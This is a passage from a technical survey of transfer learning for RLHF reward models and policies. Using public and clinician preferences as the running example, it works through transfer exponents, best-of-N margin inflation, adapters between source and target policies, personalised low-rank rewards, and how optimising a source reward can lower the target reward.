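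A simple calculation shows where a condition of this form comes from. Suppose 136,000 members of the public are almost exactly indifferent between two responses, A and B, while 130 clinicians unanimously prefer A. If everyone votes, chance alone will typically put the public's wins minus losses for A a few hundred above or below zero (the standard deviation is 369), so the public would outvote the clinicians about 36% of the time. The two groups are very far apart in log-odds, so pooling would also be inadvisable under the earlier formula for a single reward difference.

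### When the best predictor is not shared

All these rates assume that the source's best predictor is also best for the target. This can fail even when the source and target agree on every pair. If the reward is linear and the true preferences are not, the best linear approximation depends on which prompts and responses a population sees, so two groups with identical preferences can have different best predictors.

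If the assumption fails, ρ is infinite. Hanneke and Kpotufe recover a useful bound by measuring target error relative to the source's best predictor and adding that predictor's excess error on the target. No amount of source data can remove the added term. Suppose the majorities of the two populations conflict on 10% of pairs, and the clinicians split 70–30 on those pairs. The source's best predictor gets 70% of clinician votes wrong there, compared with 30% for the target's best predictor, so its excess error is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Learning from the source alone therefore cannot match a target-only predictor once that predictor's excess error is below 0.04.

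The extra error is much less pessimistic than the joint error λ. For two groups with identical tastes and 70–30 splits, λ was 0.6, but the extra error is zero because it counts only conflicts between the groups.

A power law conveniently describes how source error limits target error, but the real relationship may differ. *Help Me Help You* (2024) replaces the power law with a general function of the source error, which still depends on direction and can give smaller target errors than the transfer exponent suggests.

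### Stronger and weaker votes for the same winner

The severity example is a case of covariate shift. For posterior drift, Cai and Wei define a relative signal exponent γ. Let p_S and p_T be the probabilities that the first of two responses wins in the source and in the target. They require, for every pair, that p_S and p_T lie on the same side of ½ and that

|p_S − ½| ≥ C · |p_T − ½|^γ.

At γ = 2 and C = 1, the public may split as closely as 66–34 on a pair that clinicians decide 90–10, and as closely as 51–49 on one they decide 60–40. A larger γ means the source gives less information about exactly those pairs that are already close in the target.

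Careless voting need not raise γ. *Users as Annotators* (2025) models users who label responses while using a chatbot. In its model, an annotator of quality η chooses a response with probability ½ + η·(μ − ½), where μ is the probability that an annotator of full quality would choose it. This multiplies every margin by η, so γ is 1 and C is η. The source then loses value by a constant factor that does not grow with the dataset.

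Cai and Wei assume that p_T changes smoothly with d features, where s, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth it is. Under further regularity conditions, they show that n_S source votes are worth

n_S^((2s + d) / (2γs + d))

target votes, up to a constant. With s = 1, two features and γ = 2, 10,000 source votes are worth about 460. With ten features they are worth about 2,700, probably because much of the work is then to find votes on similar pairs at all, and source votes help with that too. When γ is below 1, a source vote is worth more than a target vote, as with a transfer exponent below 1. The formula also works with no target votes, so a developer could in principle learn the clinicians' winners from the public alone.

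These results concern identifying the better option. Suppose 90% of clinicians and 60% of the public prefer A to B. A majority of three clinicians choosing independently would favor B about 3% of the time. About 90 independent votes from the public would identify A as better just as reliably.

### The same ranking can give the wrong policy

Cai and Wei analyze only the classifier. The formula of Rafailov and colleagues extends their analysis to a trained policy. In that formula, the probability of each response depends on its reward difference and not just on its rank. A 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20, and a 60% preference to a difference of 0.41.

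In this example, the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and training uses β = 1 and unlimited votes. B's reward is zero throughout the table. The last three columns give the target's version of the training objective, which is the average target reward minus the KL penalty.

| Source preferring A | Target preferring A | Trained policy writes A | Reference policy | Trained policy | Best possible |
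|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the source preference is too weak, and the policy gets only part of the available improvement. In the second, the source preference is too strong. The policy moves so far from the reference that the penalty outweighs the gain, and training does harm even though both groups prefer A. Without the penalty, the average target reward still rises from 0.20 to 0.36. Whether this counts as negative transfer therefore depends on whether the penalty represents something the developer wants to preserve, such as the reference policy's fluency or knowledge.

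If both populations rank all the responses to a prompt in the same order, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with the target reward as well as the source reward. Probability therefore moves towards responses with higher target reward, which explains the rise in average reward. If the source reward is learned perfectly, the average target reward can't fall at any β.

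With only two responses, the developer could correct the margin by changing β by a factor of 5.4. No single change to β can correct all the margins when the source exaggerates some differences and understates others. Suppose there are three responses, which the reference policy generates equally often, and both groups rank them A, B, C.

| | A preferred to B | B preferred to C | Policy at β = 1 (A / B / C) |
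|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90% | 60% | 84% / 9% / 6% |
| Public | 60% | 90% | 57% / 38% / 4% |

The public and the clinicians prefer A to C at the same rate, 93%. But the public's policy produces B four times as often as the clinicians' policy would, and changing β cannot turn one policy into the other.

The result changes if the public reverses the top pair, with 60% preferring B to A and 90% preferring A to C. The clinicians' average reward is 1.00 under the reference policy. Training on the public's preferences raises it to 1.23 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the policy produces B almost exclusively and the average falls to 0.44, whereas with the original ranking it would have risen to 2.57. A mild disagreement about the order of two good responses can therefore do more harm than a large disagreement about margins.

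Classification theory mostly does not require this distinction. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* notes that earlier work on posterior drift modelled the voting probabilities, although classification requires only the decision rule. A policy trained with a KL penalty, however, depends on the probabilities, or at least on the reward differences they imply.

### Margins also depend on how the data were made

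A dataset can rank responses correctly but have artificial margins, even if its judge never makes a mistake. Developers often generate N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and record it as preferred to another response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the reward that Bradley–Terry training would recover if the rejected response came from an independent draw. This reward ranks responses exactly as the judge does, but its margins grow in proportion to N.

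When many responses are about equally probable, their formula puts the margin between a response at the 90th percentile and a median one at about (N − 1)·log(0.9/0.5). That corresponds to a 64% preference for the higher-ranked response at N = 2 and odds of nearly 7,000 to one at N = 16. The judge and the two responses are the same in both cases, so a developer who reads these margins as the strength of the judge's preference would be misled.

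Large margins make the ranking easier to learn, because an estimated margin still has the right winner if its error is smaller than the true margin. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* tested this in a simulation with 16 responses by spacing the true rewards evenly without changing their order. Models trained on the evenly spaced version ranked responses more accurately, though the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A source with large margins may therefore be the quickest way to learn a target's ranking but a poor way to learn how far the policy should move.

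### Which responses the source compares

Pukdee and colleagues prove a simple bound for changes in the set of compared responses. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They use the bound to compare two ways of building best-of-N data, but it holds for any two distributions over a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. It can therefore also cover differences between two populations, including differences in how they vote.

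Let every reward lie between −B and B, and let TV be the total variation between the source and target comparisons. The reward that best fits the source then has a Bradley–Terry loss on the target within

4·log(1 + e^(2B))·TV

of the best possible in the class. If the class of rewards is convex, a further step bounds the average squared error in the margins, measured against the reward that best fits the target. At B = 1 this second bound is about 162·TV. Margins then lie between −2 and 2, so their squared error can never exceed 16, and the bound is informative only when TV is below about 0.1. Two public preference datasets with different prompts would be nowhere near that close. Total variation is also symmetric, and it counts harmless differences in full, such as the unused half of the source in the cut-off example.

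A measure that Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity depends on direction. It compares the average squared difference between two candidate rewards' margins on the source comparisons with the same average on the target comparisons. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the source average to the target average over all pairs of candidate rewards. If it is 0.01, a small average squared error on the source may be 100 times as large on the target. If the source lacks a comparison that matters for the target, connectivity can be zero.

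*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* reports connectivity for real preference data. The paper trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using the internal representations of an eight-billion-parameter language model. It then tested all four rewards on prompts and responses from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, with fresh labels from a strong reward model.

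| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which both emphasise safety, did worst. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and SHP had higher connectivity than UltraFeedback's own training data but lower accuracy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* attributes SHP's lower accuracy to its smaller margins. Different judges could also explain it, since connectivity does not depend on how anyone voted. Four datasets are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

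### Many sources with the same winners

Developers usually have more than one source, and they may even treat each annotator as a separate source. Hanneke and Kpotufe's second paper covers this case under the favourable assumption that all the sources and the target have the same best predictor.

If the developer knew the order of the sources by transfer exponent, a simple near-optimal strategy would be to use only the closest few. With 20 sources and a target sample, the developer would have 21 combinations to consider instead of about two million. The best combination may exclude some sources even though all the sources share the same best predictor.

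If an algorithm doesn't know the order of the sources, adding more of them may not help at all. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, when the noise exponent ν is below 1 and each source is small, no such algorithm can guarantee a better rate than the target votes alone give. An algorithm that knew the order could reach any desired accuracy, given enough sources. Without the order, each misleading source is too small for the algorithm to identify, and together the misleading sources outweigh the good ones.

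"Small" means fewer than 2/ν − 1 votes per source, which is at most two votes at ν = 0.5 and at most 18 at ν = 0.1. Crowdsourced preference data can have this few votes per source, with thousands of annotators each judging a handful of close pairs. Applying the theorem to such data goes beyond the paper, and the theorem is a worst-case result. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that a method can do considerably better if at most a fixed fraction of the sources are far from the target.

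They describe two other ways around the problem. When ν is 1, for example because every pair has a clear majority that the best predictor matches, pooling all the sources is nearly optimal. Otherwise, an approximate ranking of the sources by exponent is enough, since swapping two with similar exponents does little harm. A developer of a clinical assistant might reasonably guess that nurses are closest to doctors, followed by medical students and then the public. This knowledge could help more than another thousand annotators.

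Extra sources also can't fill in what all of them lack. *Transfer Learning for Contextual Joint Assortment-Pricing under Cross-Market Heterogeneity* (2026) studies a seller who enters a new market with data from H others. Customers' preferences depend on d features, and s₀ of these have different weights in the new market. Over T rounds in which the seller offers K products, the worst-case loss of any strategy is at least a constant times

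√(K·(d − s₀)·T / (1 + H)) + s₀·√(K·T).

The first term, for the shared features, shrinks as markets are added, while the second doesn't. With 100 features, five of which differ, the second term is already larger with three source markets. The setting is shopping, but the same reasoning would apply to a clinical assistant. If clinicians differ from everyone else on five features of an answer, only clinicians' preferences can supply the weights for those five.

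## When the source population's policy needs only a small correction

If a developer knew that clinicians differ from everyone else in only a few respects, they could use the clinicians' votes to learn those differences and public votes to learn everything else. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this idea for policies. They give conditions under which the target population's best policy is the source population's best policy with one small component inserted, and they bound the number of target comparisons needed to learn that component.

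Their example has three patients. Two are postgraduate students in their twenties with a recurring morning headache, which they describe in different words. The third is a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain. A student doctor blames the headaches on stress and prescribes painkillers, and tells the teacher to rest, eat well and exercise. An experienced doctor orders a blood test for the headaches, because a headache after lying down can be serious, and an ECG for the teacher. The two doctors disagree about every patient, yet both treat the two headaches as the same problem and the teacher's illness as a different one. If that holds generally, a model can learn which cases belong together from the student's many decisions, and then needs only a few of the experienced doctor's decisions to learn what to do about each kind.

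### The four conditions

For a prompt x, π_S(x) is the distribution over responses that the source's best policy gives, and π_T(x) is the same for the target. Both policies optimize the standard objective with the same reference policy and β.

The two policies must group prompts alike:

π_T(x₁) = π_T(x₂) if and only if π_S(x₁) = π_S(x₂).

Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a student doctor, because understanding a patient's complaint is part of basic training. They would not expect it of crowd workers with no medical background.

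The source policy must produce every response distribution that the target policy does, though not necessarily for the same prompts. For each prompt x, there must be a prompt x′, possibly about another illness, with π_T(x) = π_S(x′). The student must be able to give all the advice the doctor gives, but may give it to the wrong patients.

The source's distributions must have a low-dimensional encoding. Specifying a distribution over responses normally takes an enormous number of values. Even a vocabulary of two tokens and a limit of ten tokens per response allow 2,046 possible responses, and so 2,045 free probabilities. The condition requires a region V of D-dimensional space, with D small, and a decoder φ that maps each point of V to a response distribution, such that every π_S(x) is φ(v) for some point v in V. Nearby points must give nearby distributions, and nearby distributions must come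 from nearby points. Zhu and colleagues find this more plausible for medical questions than for general questions, since valid medical advice is a tiny part of all possible text.

Finally, prompts with similar source outputs must have similar target outputs. For some constant L,

d(π_T(x₁), π_T(x₂)) ≤ L · d(π_S(x₁), π_S(x₂)),

where the distance d is β times the largest difference between the two log-probabilities of any response. A student who gets doses slightly wrong would satisfy this. Zhu and colleagues do not expect it to hold for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, or for raters who answer maliciously. By their own account, then, the theorem leaves out the cheapest and most common source of preferences.

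None of the conditions requires the two populations to agree. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses, A and B, and the source population reverses the target's preferences, so that 90% for A becomes 10%. If the target's percentages range from 10% to 90% across prompts, all four conditions hold with D = 1 and L = 1, and the correction is to swap the two responses. For the same populations, the joint error λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound would be 1, which makes that bound useless. The theorem still applies because it depends on how simple the relation between the two policies is, and that relation can be simple even when the policies are far apart.

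### Why an adapter is enough

Suppose the only possible recommendations are a test and painkillers. The probability of recommending the test then determines the whole distribution, so D = 1.

| Complaint | Student recommends a test | Doctor recommends a test |
|---|---|---|
| Morning headache | 10% | 90% |
| Common cold | 50% | 10% |
| Fever, nausea and back pain | 90% | 90% |

The encoding condition splits the source policy into an encoder τ, which turns the prompt into a point v = τ(x), and a decoder φ, which turns that point into a response distribution, so π_S(x) = φ(τ(x)). In the table, v is the student's percentage.

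Every target distribution occurs somewhere in the source policy, so the same decoder can produce it from some point v′. For example, the doctor's 90% and 10% both appear in the student's column.

It remains to show that v determines v′. Two prompts with the same v get the same distribution from the student. Since the two policies group prompts alike, they also get the same distribution from the doctor, and therefore have the same v′. So there is a function a, the adapter, with v′ = a(v), and

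π_T(x) = φ(a(τ(x))).

In the table, the adapter maps 10% to 90% and 50% to 10%, and leaves 90% unchanged. The similarity condition makes the adapter smooth, meaning that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

Zhu and colleagues write each point of V as a weighted average of the region's D + 1 corners, and their adapter acts on the weights. That gives the adapter a known set of inputs and outputs, which they need for the sample-size bound. They also prove that an adapter exists for every way of splitting the source policy into an encoder and decoder of this form, so training doesn't have to find one particular split.

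In the first stage of training, the developer fits the encoder and decoder to the source comparisons with the direct preference optimisation loss. In the second, the developer freezes both, inserts an adapter between them and fits only the adapter to the target comparisons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on both datasets at once could be more efficient, but they keep the stages separate to compare learning the adapter with learning the whole target policy from scratch.

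An ordinary language model can use every word of the prompt while writing, whereas the decoder φ receives only D numbers. A developer would have to build in this bottleneck, and D would have to be large enough for the numbers to encode everything that affects the answer, such as the patient's age, current medicines and exact question.

### How many target comparisons the source saves

The bounds concern the gap between a policy's average loss on the training comparisons and its expected loss on new ones. If the gap is at most ε for every policy the method could choose, the developer can trust the training loss. With a perfectly learned encoder and decoder, Zhu and colleagues show that this happens, with high probability, once the number of target comparisons reaches the order of

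(D/ε²) · (96·M·√D/ε)^D,

times a logarithmic factor. M measures how steeply the response distribution can change with the adapter's input.

Without the source, the developer has to learn the target policy as a smooth function of some general-purpose embedding of the prompt, which has D′ dimensions. The bound becomes

(D′/ε²) · (48·M·E·√D′/ε)^D′,

again times a logarithmic factor. Zhu and colleagues assume that D′ is much larger than D and that the extra factor E is much larger than one.

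The table sets M and E to 1, which favours the target-only method. It sets ε to 0.1, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. The table includes the logarithmic factors but leaves out a constant that depends on the largest reward.

| Dimension (D or D′) | Adapter only, source already learned | Whole policy from target data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ |
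| 5 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 5 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10³⁵ |

The relevant comparison is between different rows. Within a single row, the adapter appears to need more data, but only because its proof is looser. In slides for the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues use an artificial example with five-dimensional prompts and D = 1, where learning the adapter takes about 700,000 target comparisons and learning the whole policy takes about 5 × 10¹⁸, several trillion times as many.

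The exponent in the bound is the dimension of the learner's input. A learner that assumes only smoothness needs data from every small region of the input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. The outputs affect the bound much less. Most of the saving therefore comes from learning the encoder, which identifies prompts that call for the same treatment, and very little comes from the source population's view of what that treatment should be.

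The bound is far too pessimistic to guide how much data to collect. Its D = 1 figure is about 420 times MedArena's 1,571 clinician preferences. But the adapter in the medical table has only three values to learn, and 100 votes on each would be enough to estimate them to within about 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds.

### When the source merges cases that the target separates

The medical example comes close to violating the theorem's conditions. Zhu and colleagues explain that only the experienced doctor knows that a morning headache needs more investigation than a headache at another time of day. If the student blames both on stress, the medical table needs another row for evening headaches, with 10% for the student and, say, 10% for the doctor. The adapter then receives 10% for both kinds of headache and has to return 90% for morning headaches and 10% for evening ones, but a function can't return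 two different outputs for the same input.

Suppose the two kinds of headache are equally common, β is 1 and the reference policy recommends a test half the time. The best single testing rate for both kinds is then 50%, the same as the reference policy's. On the scale of the earlier two-response example, the training objective stays at 1.10, while a policy that could tell the headaches apart would reach 1.61. More votes from doctors can't close this gap while the encoder is frozen. A policy trained on the doctors' votes alone will eventually do better, and at that point the source causes negative transfer.

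The opposite mismatch is harmless. In the original three-row table, the doctor treats the morning headache and the fever alike, while the student separates them. This violates the "if and only if" in the grouping condition, but the adapter still works because it sends both 10% and 90% to 90%. The proof only needs prompts with the same source output to have the same target output. In their slides, Zhu and colleagues drop the separate grouping condition and keep the inequality with L. That inequality already implies what the proof needs, because if the distance on the right is zero, the distance on the left must be zero too.

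So the source has to make every distinction that matters to the target, and it may make others. Extra distinctions still have a drawback, because D must cover all the variation in the source policy. For example, if the public wants a gentler answer when the patient sounds worried and clinicians don't care, the encoding needs an extra dimension that the adapter must learn to ignore.

In a real language model, two prompts almost never have exactly the same response distribution. The reference policy will treat "I have a morning headache" and "I have a headache as I wake up" slightly differently, and preference training would normally preserve the difference. The grouping condition therefore holds almost automatically, and what matters is the size of L. A source policy that responds slightly differently to two prompts the target policy separates sharply is almost as bad as one that responds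 identically to both. Suppose the student recommends a test for 1% of evening headaches and 1.1% of morning ones, while the doctor recommends it for 2% and 90%. L must then be at least 40. If the adapter is steeper by the same factor, the bound rises 40-fold at D = 1 and 1,600-fold at D = 2.

The requirement that every target distribution occur exactly in the source policy is a bigger problem, because real models are unlikely to meet it. A practical version of the theorem would have to allow approximate matches and add an error term for the mismatch.

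A less decisive source can also fail this requirement by a wide margin. If the public never splits more unevenly than 60–40, then with β = 1 and an even reference policy, the source policy never gives either of two responses more than 60%, far short of the doctor's 90%. In the artificial example from the slides, the source is a flattened copy of the target, with every log-probability divided by five. The requirement can hold there only because the prompts come from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so some are extreme enough to make even the flattened policy decisive. If the reference policy treats all responses equally, this flattening is also equivalent to multiplying β by five, so a developer could undo it without an adapter.

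### What the two bounds leave out

Zhu and colleagues assume that the first stage recovers the source policy perfectly, which they call a reasonable approximation when the source dataset is much larger than the target one. But the first stage must itself learn a policy from a D′-dimensional embedding. By the reasoning behind the target-only bound, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ source comparisons at D′ = 5, whereas LMArena's release has about 136,000. Much of the saving in target data therefore comes from shifting the difficulty to the source data. This can still be worthwhile because source votes are cheap to collect, but errors from the first stage then matter. A steep adapter magnifies even a slight error in where the encoder places a prompt.

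Both formulas also give numbers of comparisons that are sufficient, not necessary, so a smaller number for one method doesn't prove that it needs less data than the other. A low-dimensional adapter is plausibly easier to learn, and Cai and Wei's rates for smooth voting probabilities also get worse as features are added. But the target-only bound allows any smooth function of the embedding, while under the theorem's conditions the target policy has a much simpler form. A target-only method might find and use that form too.

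The choice of embedding also matters. In practice, a target-only developer starts from a pretrained language model, whose representation may already separate morning headaches from evening ones. If a few of that representation's dimensions capture everything clinicians care about, training on the public's votes adds little.

A developer can't check the conditions from source data alone. The source policy can indicate how large D needs to be, but the rest depends on the unknown target policy. In their lay summary, Zhu and colleagues present the conditions as guidance on how to collect feedback, which seems the better use for them. Under this guidance, raters who understand the questions, even if they often answer wrongly, are preferable to raters who usually pick the right answer without noticing what makes a case unusual.

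The 2024 version also lacks evidence from real preferences. It has no experiments and describes an empirical evaluation as ongoing work. In the abstract of the conference version, Zhu and colleagues list the conditions, the sample-size result and a way to adapt existing architectures as contributions, but mention no experiment.

### Shared features with different weights

The exponential growth in D comes from allowing any smooth adapter. If the correction has a simpler form, the target needs far less data.

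Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same k features, and that people differ only in the weights:

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(x, y).

Here ψ(x, y) is a list of k numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ_i is person i's list of weights. The features ψ(x, y) are unknown, so the method computes them from a much longer list of d numbers, such as the output of a language model's last internal layer.

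N people each supply n comparisons, and the method fits the features and everyone's weights jointly. For a new person, the method freezes the features and fits only that person's k weights. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across the rewards still consistent with the data. The same approach can also work for a new population, such as clinicians, if a single set of weights describes it.

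Park and colleagues bound how far the new person's policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, the shortfall is at most

coverage factor × √( k·complexity/(N·n) + (k + log(1/δ))/n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage factor is large when the comparisons say little about the responses that the best policy would write. The first term under the root is the error in the shared features, which shrinks as more people contribute. The second is the error in the new person's weights, which only that person's votes can reduce.

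"Complexity" measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many different reward functions the method has to choose between. If ψ is a linear function of the d inputs, the complexity is roughly (d + N)·k, compared with d·N for fitting each person separately. With d = 4,096 inputs, k = 10 features and N = 1,000 people, the complexity is about 51,000, compared with 4.1 million for separate fits.

The gain for the new population is easier to see from the earlier formula for linear rewards, where the variance of an estimated reward difference is about 4 times the number of weights divided by the number of votes. With 1,571 clinician preferences and 4,096 weights, the typical error is about 3.2, which is too large to be useful because a 90% preference corresponds to a difference of 2.2. With ten weights on known features, the error is 0.16. Zhu and colleagues seek this kind of gain, but here it requires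 an amount of target data that a developer could collect.

Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the shortfall below a constant times the coverage factor times √(k/n). Collecting four times as many votes from each person would halve this lower bound, but adding people would not change it. For linear features, their upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √k.

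### What the source people must have in common, and how they must differ

These guarantees hold only if people in the source population disagree with one another. Park and colleagues require those people's weights to spread over all k directions, because votes reveal a feature only if people give it weight. A single reward pooled across the public has one list of weights, so it reveals only one combination of the features. The developer therefore has to know which votes came from the same person, and a dataset that records only the winners can't support this method, however large it is.

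The new population's reward must also be a combination of the same k features. If nobody in the source population cares what time of day a headache occurs, the learned features may not record it, and then no choice of weights can recover it. Clinicians who do care would have the same problem as the doctor whose student merges the two kinds of headache.

With a limited budget, recruiting more raters may help more than collecting more votes from each one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound for reward models that adapt to individual raters. If the number of raters is fixed, part of the bound remains even with unlimited examples from each. For a given number of examples, the bound is smallest when every example comes from a newly sampled rater. The bound assumes that future raters come from the same population as past ones, so adding a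 thousand members of the public would improve predictions for other members of the public, but not necessarily for clinicians.

One way to weaken the shared-feature assumption is to share some of the model's parameters instead. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models efficiently, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one of these matrices for everyone and learn a personal version of the other for each person. The shared matrix fixes the directions in which rewards can vary, and the personal one determines how far each person's reward moves along them. They prove that the resulting policies are close to optimal, apart from a bias that depends on how diverse people's preferences are. Disagreement along the shared directions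 helps the model learn them, but any other disagreement presumably adds to this bias.

Liu and colleagues report that their personalised method predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with 74.65% accuracy using Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier personalised method. With the older GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These accuracies don't measure how well a policy trained on the predictions would perform.

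Larger gains come from *LoRe* (2025), which builds each person's reward from a small set of basis rewards. *LoRe* reports better adaptation than its baselines to users absent from training. Bose, the paper's first author, writes in *Research Overview* that five to ten comparisons are enough to recover a new user's reward, and that the method improves prediction accuracy by 12% over earlier approaches. The tests used PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with more than 3,000 annotators and 200,000 comparisons in five languages.

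By comparison, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which also assumes that preferences vary in only a few dimensions, states that a separate model for each user typically requires thousands of data points. Five to ten votes are probably too few to take "recover" literally. Even with five basis rewards, the formula for linear rewards gives a typical error of 1.4 after ten votes. That is enough data to place someone among familiar types, which may be enough to predict many of their choices, but too little to measure the margins that determine how far a policy should move.

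The results for LoRe also concern new individuals, while a profession could differ from the public in ways that no individual in the source does. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) partly address this by making the reward depend on information about the user as well as on the prompt and response, again with a low-rank structure. Such a model could use the fact that someone is a clinician before that person has voted. It still needs data to learn how being a clinician changes preferences, so their method chooses policies pessimistically when the new users differ from those in the data.

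The developer can also correct the reward instead of inserting an adapter into the policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use preferences to iteratively repair hand-written rewards, which avoids learning a reward from scratch. For two populations, the developer could similarly add a learned correction to the source reward. If the correction depends on the prompt itself, it can separate morning headaches from evening ones even when the source reward treats them alike. The saving depends on the correction being simple, such as a few extra weights on features like the time of day, and the developer has to know which features to include.

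## How policy optimisation turns partial agreement into harm

A reward can be fairly accurate on the responses people compared and still produce a bad policy, because training makes the policy produce more of the responses that the reward scores too highly. To isolate this effect, suppose the developer has learned the source reward perfectly. Any harm then comes from disagreement between the source and target populations.

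### How far a policy falls short

Let π_S be the best policy by the source reward r_S, and π_T the best by the target reward r_T, with the same reference policy and β. Write J_T(π) for the target's version of the training objective, the average target reward minus the KL penalty. Rearranging the exact solution from Rafailov and colleagues gives

r_T(x, y) = β·log(π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z_T(x).

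Now substitute this for the reward in J_T(π). The KL penalty subtracts the average of β·log(π/π_ref), so π_ref cancels and leaves

J_T(π) = E[β·log Z_T(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_T).

The divergence is zero when π = π_T, so the first term is the best achievable score. It follows that

J_T(π_T) − J_T(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π_T).

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the left side the suboptimality gap. The identity holds for any policy, however it was trained. Source training therefore improves on the reference policy for this objective exactly when π_S is closer to π_T than π_ref is.

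In the earlier example, 90% of the source population and 60% of the target population preferred A. The reference policy has a divergence of 0.02 from the target's optimum, and training it on the source preferences raises this to 0.23.

When the disagreement is small compared with β, the shortfall of the source-trained policy is approximately

Var(r_S − r_T) / (2β),

where the variance is taken over π_S's responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. A given amount of disagreement costs twice as much at half the β. The variance also depends on what the trained policy writes, so it can grow during training even though neither population changes its mind.

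The reference policy's shortfall is approximately the variance of r_T divided by 2β. So under light optimisation, source training improves the regularised objective when r_S − r_T has lower variance than r_T.

Because the shortfall depends on the square of the reward error, the part caused by random errors shrinks quickly as data accumulate. Ji and colleagues study a learner that chooses among K fixed responses T times and sees a noisy score each time. With strong regularisation, its total shortfall grows roughly as K·(log T)²/β, compared with √(KT) when regularisation is weak. More data does not shrink the shortfall caused by a lasting disagreement between two populations in the same way. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortfall to compare imperfect reward models, and shows that it also limits how poorly a policy covers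 the responses the target objective favours.

### The first step of optimisation

Many developers care about the average target reward itself and treat the KL penalty only as a safeguard. To see how this average changes, start from the reference policy and lower β gradually from infinity. With t = 1/β, the policy at each point is proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r_S). A small increase in t multiplies each response's probability by one plus that increase times the amount by which its source reward exceeds the policy's average. The average target reward therefore changes at the rate

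d/dt E[r_T] = Cov(r_S, r_T),

with both sides computed under the current policy.

At t = 0 the current policy is the reference policy, so the first step of optimisation helps if the two rewards covary positively over the reference policy's responses and harms if they covary negatively. When the covariance is negative, even a β that keeps the policy very close to the reference makes it worse than no training.

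The covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, because training moves probability between responses to the same prompt and can't change which prompts the model receives. Suppose clinicians and the public both give high rewards to answers about colds and low rewards to answers about chest pain, but prefer opposite answers to each question. Their rewards could be strongly correlated across all prompts and responses, but training on the public's reward would lower the clinicians' reward from the start.

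### Four responses

Suppose the reference policy writes four responses equally often.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target reward | 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Source reward | 2 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

The populations agree exactly about A, B and C, but the source overrates D by four points. Under the reference policy, the two rewards have a covariance of 3.5 and a correlation of 0.70, so the first optimisation step raises the target objective. The next table shows the effect of stronger optimisation. "Objective" is J_T, and the last column is the correlation between the two rewards over the trained policy's responses.

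| β | A or B | C | D | Average target reward | Objective | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 54% | 2% | 44% | 0.56 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.1% | 58% | 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.88 |
| 0.5 | 21% | about 0% | 79% | −0.36 | −0.72 | −1.00 |

At first, most of the improvement comes from dropping C, which both populations dislike. By β = 2 the policy has almost stopped writing C, so there is little left to gain from that agreement. Further optimisation almost entirely shifts probability between D and the pair A and B, where the source preferences are wrong for the target.

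The average target reward peaks at about 0.58 near β = 2.5, returns to zero near β = 0.72 and approaches −1 as β goes to zero. The regularised objective falls below its starting point at a larger β, about 1.3. A developer who tracked only the source reward would see it rise throughout, from 1.00 to 2.79 at β = 0.5. The developer would not see the reversal in votes on the reference policy's responses either, because the correlation on those responses stays at 0.70.

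A correlation of 0.70 does not always lead to this outcome. Source rewards of 20, 2, −3 and −1 would have the same correlation with the target. They greatly overstate the value of A but never rank a worse response above a better one, so the average target reward would rise steadily towards 2. The correlation measures how much the populations disagree, but the damage depends on whether they disagree about the responses the source population rates highest.

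### Correlated proxies

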